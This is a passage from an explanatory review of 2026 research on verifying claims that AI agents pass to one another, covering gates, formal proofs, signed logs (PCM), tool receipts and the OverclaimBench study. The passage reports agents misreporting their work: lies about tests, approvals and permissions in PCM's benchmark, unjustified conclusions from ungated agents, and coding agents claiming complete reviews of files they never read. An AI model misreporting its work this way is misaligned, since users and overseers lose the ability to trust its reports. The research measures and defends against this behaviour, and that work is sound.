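| Same meaning as the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
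| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Unsupported detail | 0.311 | 0.021 | 0.590 | 0.029 |

In the text-only chains with one model, most of the damage came at the first agent, after which only 74.73% of claims still had the same meaning. In the mixed chain, 79.27% of claims still had the same meaning after three agents, but only 41.60% did after Mistral, the fourth, rewrote the text. Mistral was also the weakest at keeping the records, returning a complete one only 64.60% of the time. The order of models never changed, so the experiment cannot separate Mistral's own behaviour from the effect of coming fourth. Granite, the fifth model, returned 99.93% of records complete, but this was measured only against the record it had just received, so it doesn't show that records survived the whole chain.

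These results measure how faithfully agents pass claims on. Suppose the original claim is that a film came out in 2002, and there is no evidence for the date. An agent that adds three awards to the claim scores 0.5 for unsupported detail, because half of its output is new. An agent that repeats the date exactly scores 0, the best possible result, even though the date still has no evidence. With records, nearly every unsupported claim reached the end of the line intact. Cao and Dou state that their framework neither verifies claims nor blocks them. They did not test whether reading "not enough info" changes what an agent does.

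Some of the improvement may come from the form itself rather than the provenance recorded in it. Providing a field for the claim encourages an agent to copy it, whereas asking for a summary encourages rewording. Cao and Dou did not separate the effects of the form, the support status and the history. Testing a chain that used the same form without provenance would help to settle this.

A receiver can also misread a label. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?*, Ai, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether claims from molecular biology were supported, refuted or uncertain, giving it one abstract chosen by experts for each claim. Its verdicts matched the consensus in the field for only 60.3% of 406 claims, and it tended to treat missing support as refutation. An agent that receives the label "not enough info" could make the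 same mistake and reject a true claim as false.

### Fixing the rules before the evidence arrives

Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *PRIME*, describe a gate for agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. The possible conclusions have an order of strength, from "this report has a description" up to "this report is ready for investigation". PRIME works in five steps:

1. Before any check runs, a person or a model lists the combinations of checks that would justify each conclusion. Each combination is an *evidence route*. A program separate from the agent, called the runtime, stores a digital fingerprint of the list, so that nobody can rewrite the requirements after a check fails.
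2. The agent chooses which checks to run. The runtime records each condition as true, false or unknown.
3. When the agent asks to report a conclusion, the runtime looks for a completed route to that conclusion or a stronger one. If there is none, it refuses.
4. The runtime tells the agent which remaining checks could still justify the strongest conclusion within its budget.
5. If the agent stops early, the runtime can run those checks itself. Khosravi and Huo call this completion.

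The runtime writes the final answer from fixed templates, which prevents the agent from working an unsupported statement into its own prose.

In PRIME's main example, a company accepts a software vulnerability report for investigation if it has a description and meets one of two further conditions. Either the report has a severity rating and an advisory that a curator has reviewed, or it refers to a published advisory and gives the link. An agent finds the description, then finds that no curator has reviewed the advisory. Without a gate, the agent might accept the report anyway, or it might give up and conclude only that the report has a description, although a published advisory could still justify acceptance. PRIME refuses the acceptance and directs the agent to look for the published advisory. If the report refers to one and gives the link, the agent can accept it. Otherwise, the strongest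 justified conclusion is that the report has a description.

Khosravi and Huo tested PRIME on 480 tasks built from public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. An agent earns 33.3, 66.7 or 100 usefulness points for the strongest correct conclusion it reports. The highest possible average was 59.2, because many records did not support a 100-point conclusion.

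| Version | Tasks with an unjustified conclusion | Usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent sees the rules and its own results, no gate | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate that admits only the strongest conclusion | 0% | 8.1 |
| Gate that admits any justified conclusion | 0% | 30.1 |
| The same gate, with guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| The same gate, with guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

The gate alone lost correct conclusions. Usefulness fell from 38.0 to 30.1 because agents tended to stop at the first conclusion the gate would accept. An all-or-nothing gate lost far more, producing a conclusion in only 9.8% of the tasks that supported one. Guidance and completion recovered the whole loss by getting the remaining checks done. Rejecting bad answers afterwards would not have achieved this, because a retry changes the answer without adding evidence. Khosravi and Huo calculate that a perfect filter with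 unlimited retries would score at most 43.5.

The 26.7% does not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work, because 199 of the 480 tasks contained a requirement that the record could not meet. Some of these requirements were artificial. In the task behind the vulnerability example, the review flag had to equal a value that no record can have, although the real advisory's flag was set to true.

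### Whether agents act on what a record shows

The ungated agent in Khosravi and Huo's table provides some evidence on labelling. It could see which checks justified each conclusion, along with a live record of the results so far. It still reported 67 conclusions for which that record showed a failed check on every route. Displaying the record raised the rate of unjustified conclusions by 4.8 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.6).

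Unjustified conclusions probably became more common because better-informed agents answered more often. With a basic prompt, the agent gave a conclusion in 59% of the tasks that supported one, and 13.0% of all tasks ended in an unjustified conclusion. When the agent could see the rules and the record, it gave a conclusion in 99% of the tasks that supported one, but the share of all tasks ending in an unjustified conclusion doubled. Nothing in the record stopped the agent from ignoring a failed check.

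The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024. Two other small open models, gpt-oss-20b and Mistral-Small-24B, reported unjustified conclusions in 17.7% and 19.4% of tasks. Current frontier models may take a failed check more seriously. The agents were also reading their own records, and might trust another agent's records more or less. This is still a harder test of labels than Cao and Dou's, whose agents only had to pass a claim along. A record can preserve a claim's status over several steps, but a system that must prevent action on unsupported claims shouldn't rely on the receiving agent to enforce that status.

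### What PRIME's guarantee depends on

Khosravi and Huo prove that no behaviour by the agent can get an unauthorised conclusion past the gate. The proof assumes that the runtime records results faithfully and that the templates express only authorised conclusions. An authorised conclusion can still be false, and they bound the probability of that:

P(user sees a false conclusion) ≤ P(rules are wrong) + P(a recorded result is wrong).

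In the 480 tasks, both terms on the right were zero by design, because the rules that PRIME enforced also defined the correct answers and exact programs read the fields. The 0% therefore confirms that the gate works as built. Two further experiments show what happens when the rules or the results can be wrong.

In 240 tasks, the agent had to judge whether a text met a condition and quote a passage word for word. The runtime could check the quotation but not the judgement, and about 10% of the judgements it accepted were wrong. PRIME with guidance reported false conclusions in 4.6% of these tasks, compared with 4.2% for the ungated agent, so the gate no longer gave any measurable protection. Asking the same model for a second opinion, without showing it the first, reduced the rate of false conclusions to 0.8%. The second opinion blocked 19 wrong judgements but also 46 correct ones, and usefulness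 fell from 57.5 to 55.1.

For the other experiment, a model wrote the rules from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. Khosravi and Huo compared PRIME's conclusions with those of an independent tracker. PRIME with completion overstated the case for 3.2% of 600 trials, while the ungated agent overstated none, though it often reached a weaker conclusion. The model-written rules left out extensions that sponsors can obtain by filing a certification, and the gate applied the rules despite this omission. In a larger sample of 1,999 trials, 55 of the 70 overstatements involved such an extension.

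Under stricter conditions, PRIME is also guaranteed to reach the strongest supported conclusion. The rules must be correct, the checks exact, the evidence available in known places, and the budget large enough. PRIME may need a larger budget than the successful route alone requires. In one of Khosravi and Huo's examples, two checks would establish the strongest supported conclusion, but PRIME needs five because it first pursues a stronger conclusion that turns out to be false.

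### Proving a claim from a table

*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026) describes EG-VAR, a gate for claims that follow from a table of data. EG-VAR marks a claim "verified" only if Lean, a language for formal proofs, accepts a proof of the claim from values that a tool read from the table. If Lean rejects every attempted proof, EG-VAR abstains.

One of Ren's examples is the claim that Alabama has the highest rate of HIV. The claim first needs a formal version, a query for the state with the largest value in the relevant column. A fixed tool finds the row with that value and reads the name in its "state" column. The tool's output comes with an attestation that the model cannot create itself. This output establishes only what certain cells contain, so a rule written for this table, called a *lift*, adds that the "state" column identifies what each row is about. The model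 then writes a proof that combines the cell values with the lift, and Lean checks it.

On 120 unambiguous questions about tables, EG-VAR answered all 120 correctly. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 114 (95%) when it had the same tools but no proof requirement. In this comparison, EG-VAR received the formal version of each claim ready-made. Ren then had a model do the translation as well:

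| Outcome for 120 claims | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| Wrong translation into formal terms | 4 (3.3%) | 2 (1.7%) |
| No answer | 8 | 6 |
| Ambiguous claim or benchmark error | 7 | 7 |

For Sonnet, the benefit over using the tools without proofs looks small. At best, the gate reduced wrong answers from six to four but left eight claims unanswered. A wrong translation is also harder to notice than an ordinary mistake, because Lean can accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Ren acknowledges that a wrong lift can likewise certify a wrong claim, and a table of country populations needed 63 lifts.

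A "Verified" label also doesn't guarantee that the table is right. Ren altered some tables to contradict well-known facts, for example by giving Italy a GDP of $50. On 20 questions about the most heavily altered tables, Sonnet with tools followed the table 16 times and EG-VAR followed it all 20 times. Following the table is correct for a system that reports what a source implies, but here it meant certifying false statements.

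EG-VAR uses labels as well as a gate. It grades evidence as verified, supported, plausible or speculative, and a conclusion can't have a higher grade than its weakest premise. Agents may lower a grade but never raise it. Several agents can therefore pass on and use a plausible claim without their repetition making it "verified".

### Four types of claim and how to check them

Most of what agents tell each other does not follow from a single table of data. *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a message format in which the sender declares what a claim is based on, which determines how the receiver checks it. The name is a term from classical Indian philosophy for a means of gaining valid knowledge. The table illustrates the four types of basis with claims that an insurance agent might make.

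| Type | Example | Verification rule | Where a model's judgement may enter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measurement | The applicant's credit score is 720 | Fetch the record and compare the value | Nowhere, if the field is clear |
| Citation | Company policy sets a minimum score of 700 | Fetch the source and find the quoted passage | Deciding whether the passage supports the claim |
| Inference | The applicant qualifies for tier 2 pricing | Apply the named rule to the stated premises again | Applying the rule, if no program can do it |
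| Analogy | This case resembles one approved last year | Calculate the similarity again | Scoring the similarity, if there is no fixed formula |

Each check in Pramāṇa returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable", and a check that runs out of time counts as unverifiable. Pramāṇa records these results without blocking claims between agents, but it shows users only the claims that have passed.

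Kadaboina uses the example of offering an applicant tier 2 pricing. The policy requires debts below 40% of income, a credit score of at least 700 and no insurance claims in three years. One check compares the applicant's figures with the stored record, another confirms that the policy contains the rule, and a third applies the rule to the figures. Repeating the third check gives the same answer if a program applies the rule, but if a language model applies it, the answer may change between runs even at the same settings. An auditor can then use the record of the check to see what the model received and compare the verdicts. No check in the format establishes that the pricing rule is fair or statistically sound.

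The check on citations is repeatable partly because it establishes only that the passage exists, as does the "cited" grade that He and colleagues use. The check on analogies has a more obvious gap, because if the sender leaves out the similarity score, the claim passes as long as the calculation returns any number, however low. Kadaboina advises regulated organisations to reject analogies without a score.

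None of these checks helps if the sender controls the source. If an agent cites a page it wrote itself, the checker will find the passage and confirm that the page has not changed since the agent cited it, even though the same party wrote the claim and the evidence. A measurement has the same weakness if the sender can edit the stored record. Kadaboina, whose design assumes honest sources, describes this attack as observable but not prevented, because an auditor can see which address the claim relied on but the check still passes. The receiver needs an independent reason to trust the source, such as a list of approved publishers or a signature from a party other than the sender.

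Kadaboina has not tested whether the format reduces unsupported claims among agents. An exhaustive search of 38,563 possible states found no breach of the format's rules, such as the system both suppressing a claim and showing it to a user. In a small separate experiment on model judges, the usual alternative, a panel of three Anthropic models caught 98 of 100 planted bugs in short programs by majority vote. It also flagged 27 of the 100 original programs, though some of those contained real faults that their tests had missed.

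### Grading the agents that passed a claim on

Sometimes a receiver cannot repeat any check, because the page has gone, the event is over or the model that read the document is no longer available. The receiver can still consider how reliable each agent in the chain has been. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) takes this approach from Islamic scholarship on hadith, reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. Scholars required each report to come with its *isnād*, the full chain of people who passed it on, and graded those people in a discipline called *rijāl*.

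In Raja's version, the transmitters are sources, programs, models and people. Each one gets a grade of reliable, acceptable, weak or rejected for each subject. A chain gets the grade of its weakest member, and a chain with a gap can be graded weak at best. Agreement between independent chains can raise a claim's grade. A separate check compares the claim's content with what the system already holds. The two results together determine whether the system serves the claim, sends it to a person for review or quarantines it.

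Raja gives the example of a formula for the momentum of a photon, p = h/λ. It comes from a trusted textbook through a reliable text extractor, but the model that processed it is new and ungraded, so the chain gets a middling grade. The content check finds that the knowledge base already gives momentum as p = mv, so the claim goes to a reviewer. The reviewer qualifies p = h/λ as belonging to quantum physics and p = mv as belonging to classical physics.

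To test the method, Raja took 20,000 claims from physics textbooks and simulated four transmitters that corrupted 1%, 2%, 15% and 18% of the claims they handled. Using an audited sample, the system assigned suitable grades to three of them. It rejected the 15% transmitter and quarantined all 4,057 claims that had passed through it. About 85% of those claims would have been undamaged, so grading transmitters instead of claims blocked many sound claims. The system never graded the 18% transmitter because the sample contained too few of its claims in any one subject.

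The system served no corrupted claims, but it served only 4.8% of all claims. Its content check was inconclusive for most real sentences, so those claims went to review. Raja could not raise the share of claims served enough to compare the system fairly with an ungated one, and does not assert that it has an advantage.

A sound claim can recover from a weak chain through corroboration, which requires independent chains. Raja's system looks for shared transmitters, model families and original sources, but it would still count two textbooks as independent if both repeated the same established mistake. When Raja compared two physics textbooks by different authors, the system upgraded the claim in all 104 matched pairs, but the test included no pairs that it should have refused.

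## Signed records of what an agent did

A receiving agent can reopen a cited page or recalculate a figure. To check a claim about a past event, such as a test run or a manager's approval, it needs a record that the agent making the claim could not have written. Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM), a protocol Ghosh published in October 2026, is designed to supply such records.

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B, which can pay customers, to refund $120 on order 81. A says that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund tests passed, and that it fetched the order from the right server. If Alice never gave that approval, B may pay out money that nobody authorised.

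### From tool call to verdict

PCM adds a service called an *attesting signer*, which A can contact but not control. It holds the signing keys and keeps a log of A's actions. The refund request goes through five steps:

1. Before each tool call, A asks the signer, which allows the call, flags it, refuses it or puts it to a person. Here it asks Alice to approve a permission with exact terms: up to $200, on order 81 only, for one hour. The signer logs the question and her answer.
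2. For calls that matter, such as the refund tests, a separate program called an *executor* runs the call and reports the result to the signer. A can run other calls itself, and the signer marks those results as A's own reports.
3. A writes its message to B and attaches log records to each claim. The signer confirms that the message names A as the sender, adds the time and a fresh random number, and signs the whole message. It does not check whether the claims are true.
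4. B checks the signature, confirms that the records come from the log, and compares them with the claims. B already holds the signer's public key, so it doesn't need to contact A or the signer.
5. B marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed.

A claim is *proven* if a record by someone other than A establishes it. It is *unproven* if A sent no evidence, or if the evidence is only A's word or shows less than the claim, such as only an attempt to connect to a server. It has *failed* if the evidence is invalid, contradicts the claim or contains nothing that matches it.

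Ghosh's demonstration shows how small changes to the refund message alter B's verdict:

| What A sends | B's verdict |
| --- | --- |
| A $120 refund request with the records of Alice's approval | Accept |
| The same request, plus a claim without evidence that the tests passed | Accept, with the test claim marked unproven |
| The same request, with one of the approval records altered | Reject |
| A $500 refund request with the records of Alice's approval | Reject, because the amount is over her limit |

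When A asked the signer to sign a message in B's name, the signer refused.

PCM lets the receiver either label unsupported claims or refuse them. The two sides agree in advance on a definition of a refund request, which can list the claims that need proof. In strict mode, B rejects any request that lacks proof of a listed claim. Outside strict mode, B accepts such a request with a warning, and Ghosh advises treating the unproven parts as testimony.

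### Hashes, signatures and inclusion proofs

A *hash* is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs the data, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that this key signed it and that the data has not changed since.

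PCM arranges the log as a *Merkle tree* so that B can check that a record belongs to one fixed history. Signing each record separately would show only that the record was genuine. The signer hashes every record, hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the *root*, remains. It then signs the root together with the number of records. Altering, removing or reordering any record would change the root. The IETF's *RFC 9162*, an internet standard for public logs of website certificates, also uses a Merkle tree.

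An *inclusion proof* shows that a record is in the tree without revealing the others. Suppose the log has eight records and A wants to cite the third. A sends B that record and three hashes: the hash of record 4, the combined hash of records 1 and 2, and the combined hash of records 5 to 8. B hashes record 3, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and checks that the final hash matches the signed root. A proof for a log of *n* records needs about log₂ *n* hashes, so a log of a million records needs 20. In Ghosh's worked example, the log has nine records and each proof contains four hashes.

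Even with the tree, a dishonest signer could keep two logs and show them to different receivers. PCM lets receivers require extra signatures from outside *witnesses*, who sign a new root only if it is consistent with every earlier one they have seen.

Records can also contain private details, so for each call the log holds a hash of the inputs mixed with a secret random value. To reveal one call's inputs, A sends them to B with the random value, and B recalculates the hash. B can then read the terms that Alice approved without seeing the inputs to A's other calls.

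### Self-reported and independently recorded results

A sender's own signature establishes only who wrote the message. In Ghosh's tests, a receiver that relied on the sender's signature and also watched for repeated messages accepted 682 of 712 false messages. The 30 it rejected were replays, which are old messages sent again.

The signer's signature on a message adds little if B ignores the evidence inside, because the signer signs whatever A writes in its own name. A receiver that checked only this signature accepted 643 of the same 712.

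The signer logs the results that A reports, so A can get a valid inclusion proof for a false result. The proof shows that A reported a pass, not that the tests passed. PCM therefore distinguishes results by who supplied them. Ghosh labels results that the agent reports *T1* and results that an executor or similar outside service reports *T2*. The signer assigns the label based on who reported the result, in a field that the agent can't fill in. A claim with only T1 evidence always counts as unproven rather than failed, because it may well be true.

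Ghosh compares this rule with SLSA, a security framework for software builds, under which the build platform, rather than the build's own steps, should produce the record of a build. The table shows how the distinction applies to PCM's four types of claim.

| Claim | What proves it | What leaves it unproven |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The tests passed | An executor's record that this exact command ran and finished without an error | The agent's own report of the run |
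| A named person approved | Linked records of the person's answer, the question and the call it concerned | An approval that may not cover this request, if the claim says that it does |
| The agent reached a server | A network monitor's record of a connection, or an executor's record of a successful request | A record of an attempt to connect |
| The agent wrote a file | An executor's record of the write, with content that matches the stated hash | The agent's own report of the write |

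### Genuine records behind false claims

Logs with inclusion proofs are an established technology, and Ghosh found that most of the difficulty lay in deciding which records support which claims. For example, agents name their own calls, so under an early draft of PCM, an agent could give a harmless file-reading call a name that suggested an approved refund, get a person to approve that call, and then cite the approval. PCM now also requires the record of the question the person answered and the record of the call the question was about.

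An approval can also be genuine but for a different request. In the first version that Ghosh tested, a receiver that relied on the verdict accepted a request for $50 based on an approval for $5, because PCM left it to the receiver to compare the two. Ghosh then added an option that treats an approval claim as proven only if the approval covers the request in the message.

Two programs can also interpret the same text differently. In one benchmark case, the operating system and PCM's rules interpreted a server's address differently, so PCM certified contact with a server that the agent had never reached. PCM now treats an address as unreadable if common programs interpret it differently, which leaves the claim unproven. Because some command lines report success whether or not the tests pass, PCM accepts a test command only if it is a single plain command that begins with one of 42 listed test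 programs.

Permissions need their own rules because one agent may pass its authority on to another. If Alice had allowed it, A could have let a third agent refund up to $100 on order 81 for the next half hour. A could not have raised the limit to $300, changed the order or extended the deadline. The signer checks each step before signing it, and B checks the whole chain again. In Ghosh's benchmark, this second check rejected all 11 permissions in a group that simulated a faulty signer.

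### The PCM-Lies benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real runs of the signer. In these runs, test suites passed and failed, agents fetched pages from a local server and wrote files, and test identities answered requests for approval. Ghosh labelled each message according to what had happened in the run. There were 712 lies in 16 classes, including invented events, failures reported as successes, altered records, evidence from another agent's run, replays and widened permissions. The rest were true, though some lacked evidence or had unusual formatting.

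PCM rejected 626 lies, accepted 76 with a warning that something was unproven, and accepted 10 (1.4%) without a warning. The protection therefore depends partly on B, because 86 lies (12%) would get through if B ignored the warnings.

The comparison starts with plain A2A (Agent2Agent), Google's standard for messages between agents, which gives the receiver no way to check a claim. Ghosh also modelled six schemes already in use and a combination of three of them.

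| Receiver | What it checks | Lies accepted, of 712 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain A2A | Nothing | 712 (100%) |
| A2A with signed Agent Cards | The sender's published profile | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | The sender's signature and the intended recipient | 702 (98.6%) |
| HTTP message signatures | The sender's signature and whether the message is a repeat | 682 (95.8%) |
| SCITT | Whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 (77.2%) |
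| Mastercard Verifiable Intent | Signed authorisations for purchases | 509 (71.5%) |
| AP2, an agent payments protocol | Signed authorisations for purchases | 504 (70.8%) |
| AP2, SCITT and HTTP signatures together | All of their checks | 365 (51.3%) |
| PCM | Whether independent records establish each claim | 10 (1.4%) |

SCITT caught many forged or missing records, but it has no rule about which record supports which claim, so a sender could attach a true record to a false statement. The two payment schemes caught most lies about permission but accepted all 450 lies about tests, servers and files, which purchase authorisations aren't designed to check. The combined receiver accepted just over half of the lies and rejected 16 of 83 honest messages.

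Ghosh built versions of these rivals from their published specifications and did not run their actual software, so a modelling error could have counted against them. At least one known uncertainty works in their favour. AP2 rejected 63 false approvals only because the benchmark lacked some of the values AP2 needs, and otherwise it would have accepted up to 567 lies.

Before the first run, Ghosh wrote down four hypotheses, in a note with no public timestamp. Two of them failed:

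- **PCM will accept no lies.** This failed, because it accepted 10.
- **At least 99% of honest claims with independent evidence will be proven.** This failed, because 76 of 78 were (97.4%). In both misses, the agent had reached a server that replied "not found". The executor logged the reply as an error, and PCM rejected an honest message.
- **Claims that rest only on the agent's own report will all be unproven.** This held for all 72.
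- **Two separately written verifiers will always agree.** This held for all 926 messages.

Ghosh wrote the protocol, its reference software and the benchmark, so PCM was tested only on lies its own designer thought of. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies, 13 of which did not involve stale evidence. Ghosh fixed the faults behind those 13, along with a disagreement between the verifiers, then obtained the final results on a set that shared 875 messages with the first. The second run produced no false accepts unrelated to stale evidence, which confirms that the repairs worked, but lies written by someone else might expose new faults, as the first set did.

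The rate of 1.4% also depends on the mix of lies. The benchmark contained 10 messages whose evidence was genuine but out of date, and PCM accepted every one. If half the lies in a workplace were like this, PCM would miss about half of all lies there. Ghosh's 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 2.6% does not account for a different mix.

PCM's strict checking also causes problems for some honest senders. Of 35 true messages with unusual spellings or number formats, it accepted five outright, accepted 12 with a warning and rejected 18. Senders who follow the specification would avoid most of these problems.

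The direct overhead is small. A message with one claim is typically 4.2 to 6.1 kilobytes, or 7 to 13 times the size of the same request without proof, and a message with three claims is about 11.7 kilobytes. Checking takes a median of 0.8 or 1.2 milliseconds, depending on the verifier. The evidence uses none of B's context because no language model has to read it. The sender waits about a second for the signer to publish a root that covers its latest records. These figures exclude the work of setting up a signer and routing every important call through an executor, which is probably the larger part of the overhead.

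### When a true record is out of date

All 10 accepted lies relied on stale evidence. In five, a test suite passed, the code changed, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, an agent wrote a file twice and cited the first version. PCM accepted them because its claims state only that something happened, not that the result is still current. An agent that had forgotten its last edit could send the same message without intending to deceive.

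Ghosh gives receivers three checks that they can apply already:

- **Limit the age of the evidence.** B refuses a claim if the oldest record attached to it is more than, say, a few minutes old. B uses the oldest record because a sender could add newer ones to make the evidence look fresh.
- **Compare it with the last known change.** If B knows when the code or the order last changed, it refuses anything older.
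- **Compare the file itself.** If B has the file, it can calculate the hash and compare it with the claim.

Only the last of these completely rules out a later change. An age limit works poorly for slow tests because the attached records include the signer's decision to allow the run, which is made before the run starts. If a test suite takes 30 minutes, the limit must be longer than 30 minutes, which gives the code time to change.

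For a later version of PCM, Ghosh proposes that the signer add to each message a pointer to the sender's most recent record. The sender would then have to attach every record from the cited event up to that one. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so B would notice a gap, and a later failure of the same suite would invalidate the claim. Each later record would add about one kilobyte. The scheme would not detect changes by other programs, failures in the agent's other sessions, or failures before the cited event. An agent could therefore still rerun an unreliable suite until it passed and cite only the last run. A companion proposal has the executor record which version of the code it tested.

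Because the sender chooses what to attach, PCM also cannot prove that something did not happen. Agent A can show that Alice approved the refund, but not that it has asked nobody else to pay the same refund. Sending every later record would reduce this problem only within one session of one agent.

### Who has to be trusted

Under PCM, B trusts the signer instead of the agent. Anyone who obtains the signer's private key can forge messages, permissions and log records, because one key signs all three. Witnesses make a forged log easier to detect but do not sign messages or permissions. A signer is still easier to defend than an agent because it has a few fixed functions, runs no language model and can be kept on a separate machine.

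The executor must be trusted in the same way, because a false result from it becomes a T2 record. Even a true T2 record does not show that the work was good. The refund tests may check nothing important, and Alice may have approved the request without reading it. A PCM record establishes only that something happened, whereas *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) requires a formal proof that an action will respect agreed limits before the action runs.

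If A and B belong to different companies, B also needs to know who runs the signer. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (Li and Xia, 2026) describes a cloud provider that receives an order from a customer's agent. The customer can supply a log, but the customer controls that log, and the provider needs to check the customer's account.

To avoid this, the other party to the action can write the record. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) proposes that each service an agent calls should sign a receipt for what it received and returned. In the refund example, the server that supplied order 81 would sign the receipt, and neither A nor the company running A could forge its signature. The service publishes the receipt in a public log, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it.

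Figuera's design serves a different purpose from PCM's. It lets an owner audit an agent, but does not by itself give B anything to check. It also covers fewer events. If A's company runs the refund tests on its own machines, for example, there is no outside service to sign a receipt. A service could collude with the company that runs the agent, and an agent that avoids calling a service leaves no receipt. Figuera also concedes that services currently have no reason to issue receipts.

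Some signing is already in commercial use. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic signs blocks of its models' reasoning so that its own system can later confirm that Claude wrote them. Only Anthropic can make this check. Records that outsiders can verify would need further specification.

### Matching an agent's prose to its receipts

PCM's claims have four fixed forms, but agents mostly report their work in ordinary sentences. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a March 2026 system that checks such sentences against receipts for the agent's tool calls. In one of Basu's examples, an assistant tells its user, "you have 3 emails from Alice about the deadline."

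In NabaOS, the model asks for an email search, and the surrounding software, called the runtime, carries it out. The runtime writes a receipt with the tool's name, hashes of the input and output, the number of results, and selected facts such as the senders' names. It authenticates the receipt with a secret key that the model never sees. The model receives the search results and the receipt's identifier, then writes its answer and labels each claim with a type and the receipt it relies on. The types come from the same Indian theory of knowledge as Kadaboina's, and each has its own check:

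- **Direct observation**, such as "Alice sent three emails". NabaOS compares the number and the name with the receipt.
- **Inference**, such as "Alice seems worried". NabaOS confirms only that the emails behind the inference exist.
- **Absence**, such as "there are no emails from Alice". The receipt must show zero results.
- **Outside source**, such as a forecast that the model attributes to Reuters. NabaOS confirms that the agent fetched a page from that source.

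A comparison has a similar check, and NabaOS flags anything else as ungrounded. The model has to supply the labels, which Claude did about 92% of the time, GPT-4 88% and open models 85%. NabaOS treats an answer without labels as entirely ungrounded, though it can still catch some errors there, such as a number that doesn't match a receipt.

Basu tested the system on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. The assistant's answer was correct in 600 of them. Basu inserted an error in each of the other 1,200, with 200 examples of each type of error.

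| Inserted error | Share detected |
| --- | --- |
| Reference to a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as an observation | 82.3% |
| Web address that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

NabaOS flagged 4% of the correct answers and added about 12 milliseconds to each response. The best alternative Basu tested, a trained classifier, detected 68% of the errors and flagged 10% of the correct answers.

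The figure for web addresses comes from a different method. When another company's agent does the research, NabaOS does not control its tool calls and has no receipts for them, so it fetches every cited page again. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds and can go wrong if a site blocks the request or the page has changed.

Basu's overall detection rate of 91% does not match the table's rates for the six types of error. Each type has the same number of examples, so the overall rate should be the average of the six, about 87%. The rates for the four languages average about 91%, and Basu does not explain the difference. The inserted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. Basu created a false reference to a tool call by adding an identifier that matched no receipt, which is exactly what NabaOS checks for.

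Claims without evidence were often true here too. Of the claims NabaOS labeled "Fully Verified", 98.7% were correct, but so were 71.2% of those it labeled ungrounded.

NabaOS protects a user from a model's mistakes better than it protects one company from another. The same secret key creates and checks a receipt, so anyone who can check one can also forge one. PCM avoids this by using public keys. Figuera adds that the runtime belongs to whoever operates the agent, so its receipts don't protect against a dishonest operator.

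*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the signing key to a separate process and does not depend on the model to label its claims. A small classifier looks for sentences in which the model claims to have completed an action, and a program then searches for a signed receipt for a matching successful call. Maxwell tested the system on 60 answers that two open models gave after real tool calls, some of which failed or crashed. The system caught 25 of the 26 answers with unsupported claims, but it also flagged 13 of the 34 sound ones. Seven of these false alarms came from sentences in which the agent reported trying something and failing, candour that an evidence requirement should encourage. The other six involved tools whose names the system did not recognise.

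The receipts mattered more than the method of matching them. Without receipts, the classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 58%. Mistral NeMo 12B, a general-purpose language model given a list of the successful calls, caught all 26 unsupported answers but raised 12 false alarms and took about eight times as long. Neither method would catch a tool that falsely reports success, because the agent's claim would match a validly signed receipt.

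## Coding agents that must show their work

The value of receipts and signed records depends on how reliable agents' reports are without them. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* using OverclaimBench, a September 2026 benchmark in which coding agents review large sets of files without being asked for proof. An *overclaim* is a report of work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as a statement that it read a file it never opened. Identifying one requires no judgment about the agent's intentions or the quality of its work.

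The benchmark has five tasks: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, a decision on whether to release a payments service, a check of a collection of mathematical proofs, and a work plan drawn from a software team's backlog. Each ends in a short brief for the user. The smallest tasks have 100 files and the largest more than 500, but every set of files fits within each proprietary model's context window. Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each set, such as a fraud alarm whose response had been switched off. All the tools worked. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to hide anything and included a request to report how it had scoped the review.

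A program counted a file as read if the agent's tool results contained at least one line found only in that file. If the agent had missed any file, a judge model compared the agent's final report with the list of missed files. The judge classed the report as an *admission* if it disclosed that the review was incomplete, an *omission* if it didn't mention this, and an *overclaim* if it said the review was complete. Smyth and colleagues call omissions and overclaims *misleading*.

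Twelve models produced 1,140 runs. The agents left at least one file unread in 774 of them (67.9%), and 80.4% of the reports on those incomplete reviews were misleading. The table gives the results for seven of the models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
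| GPT-5.6-sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
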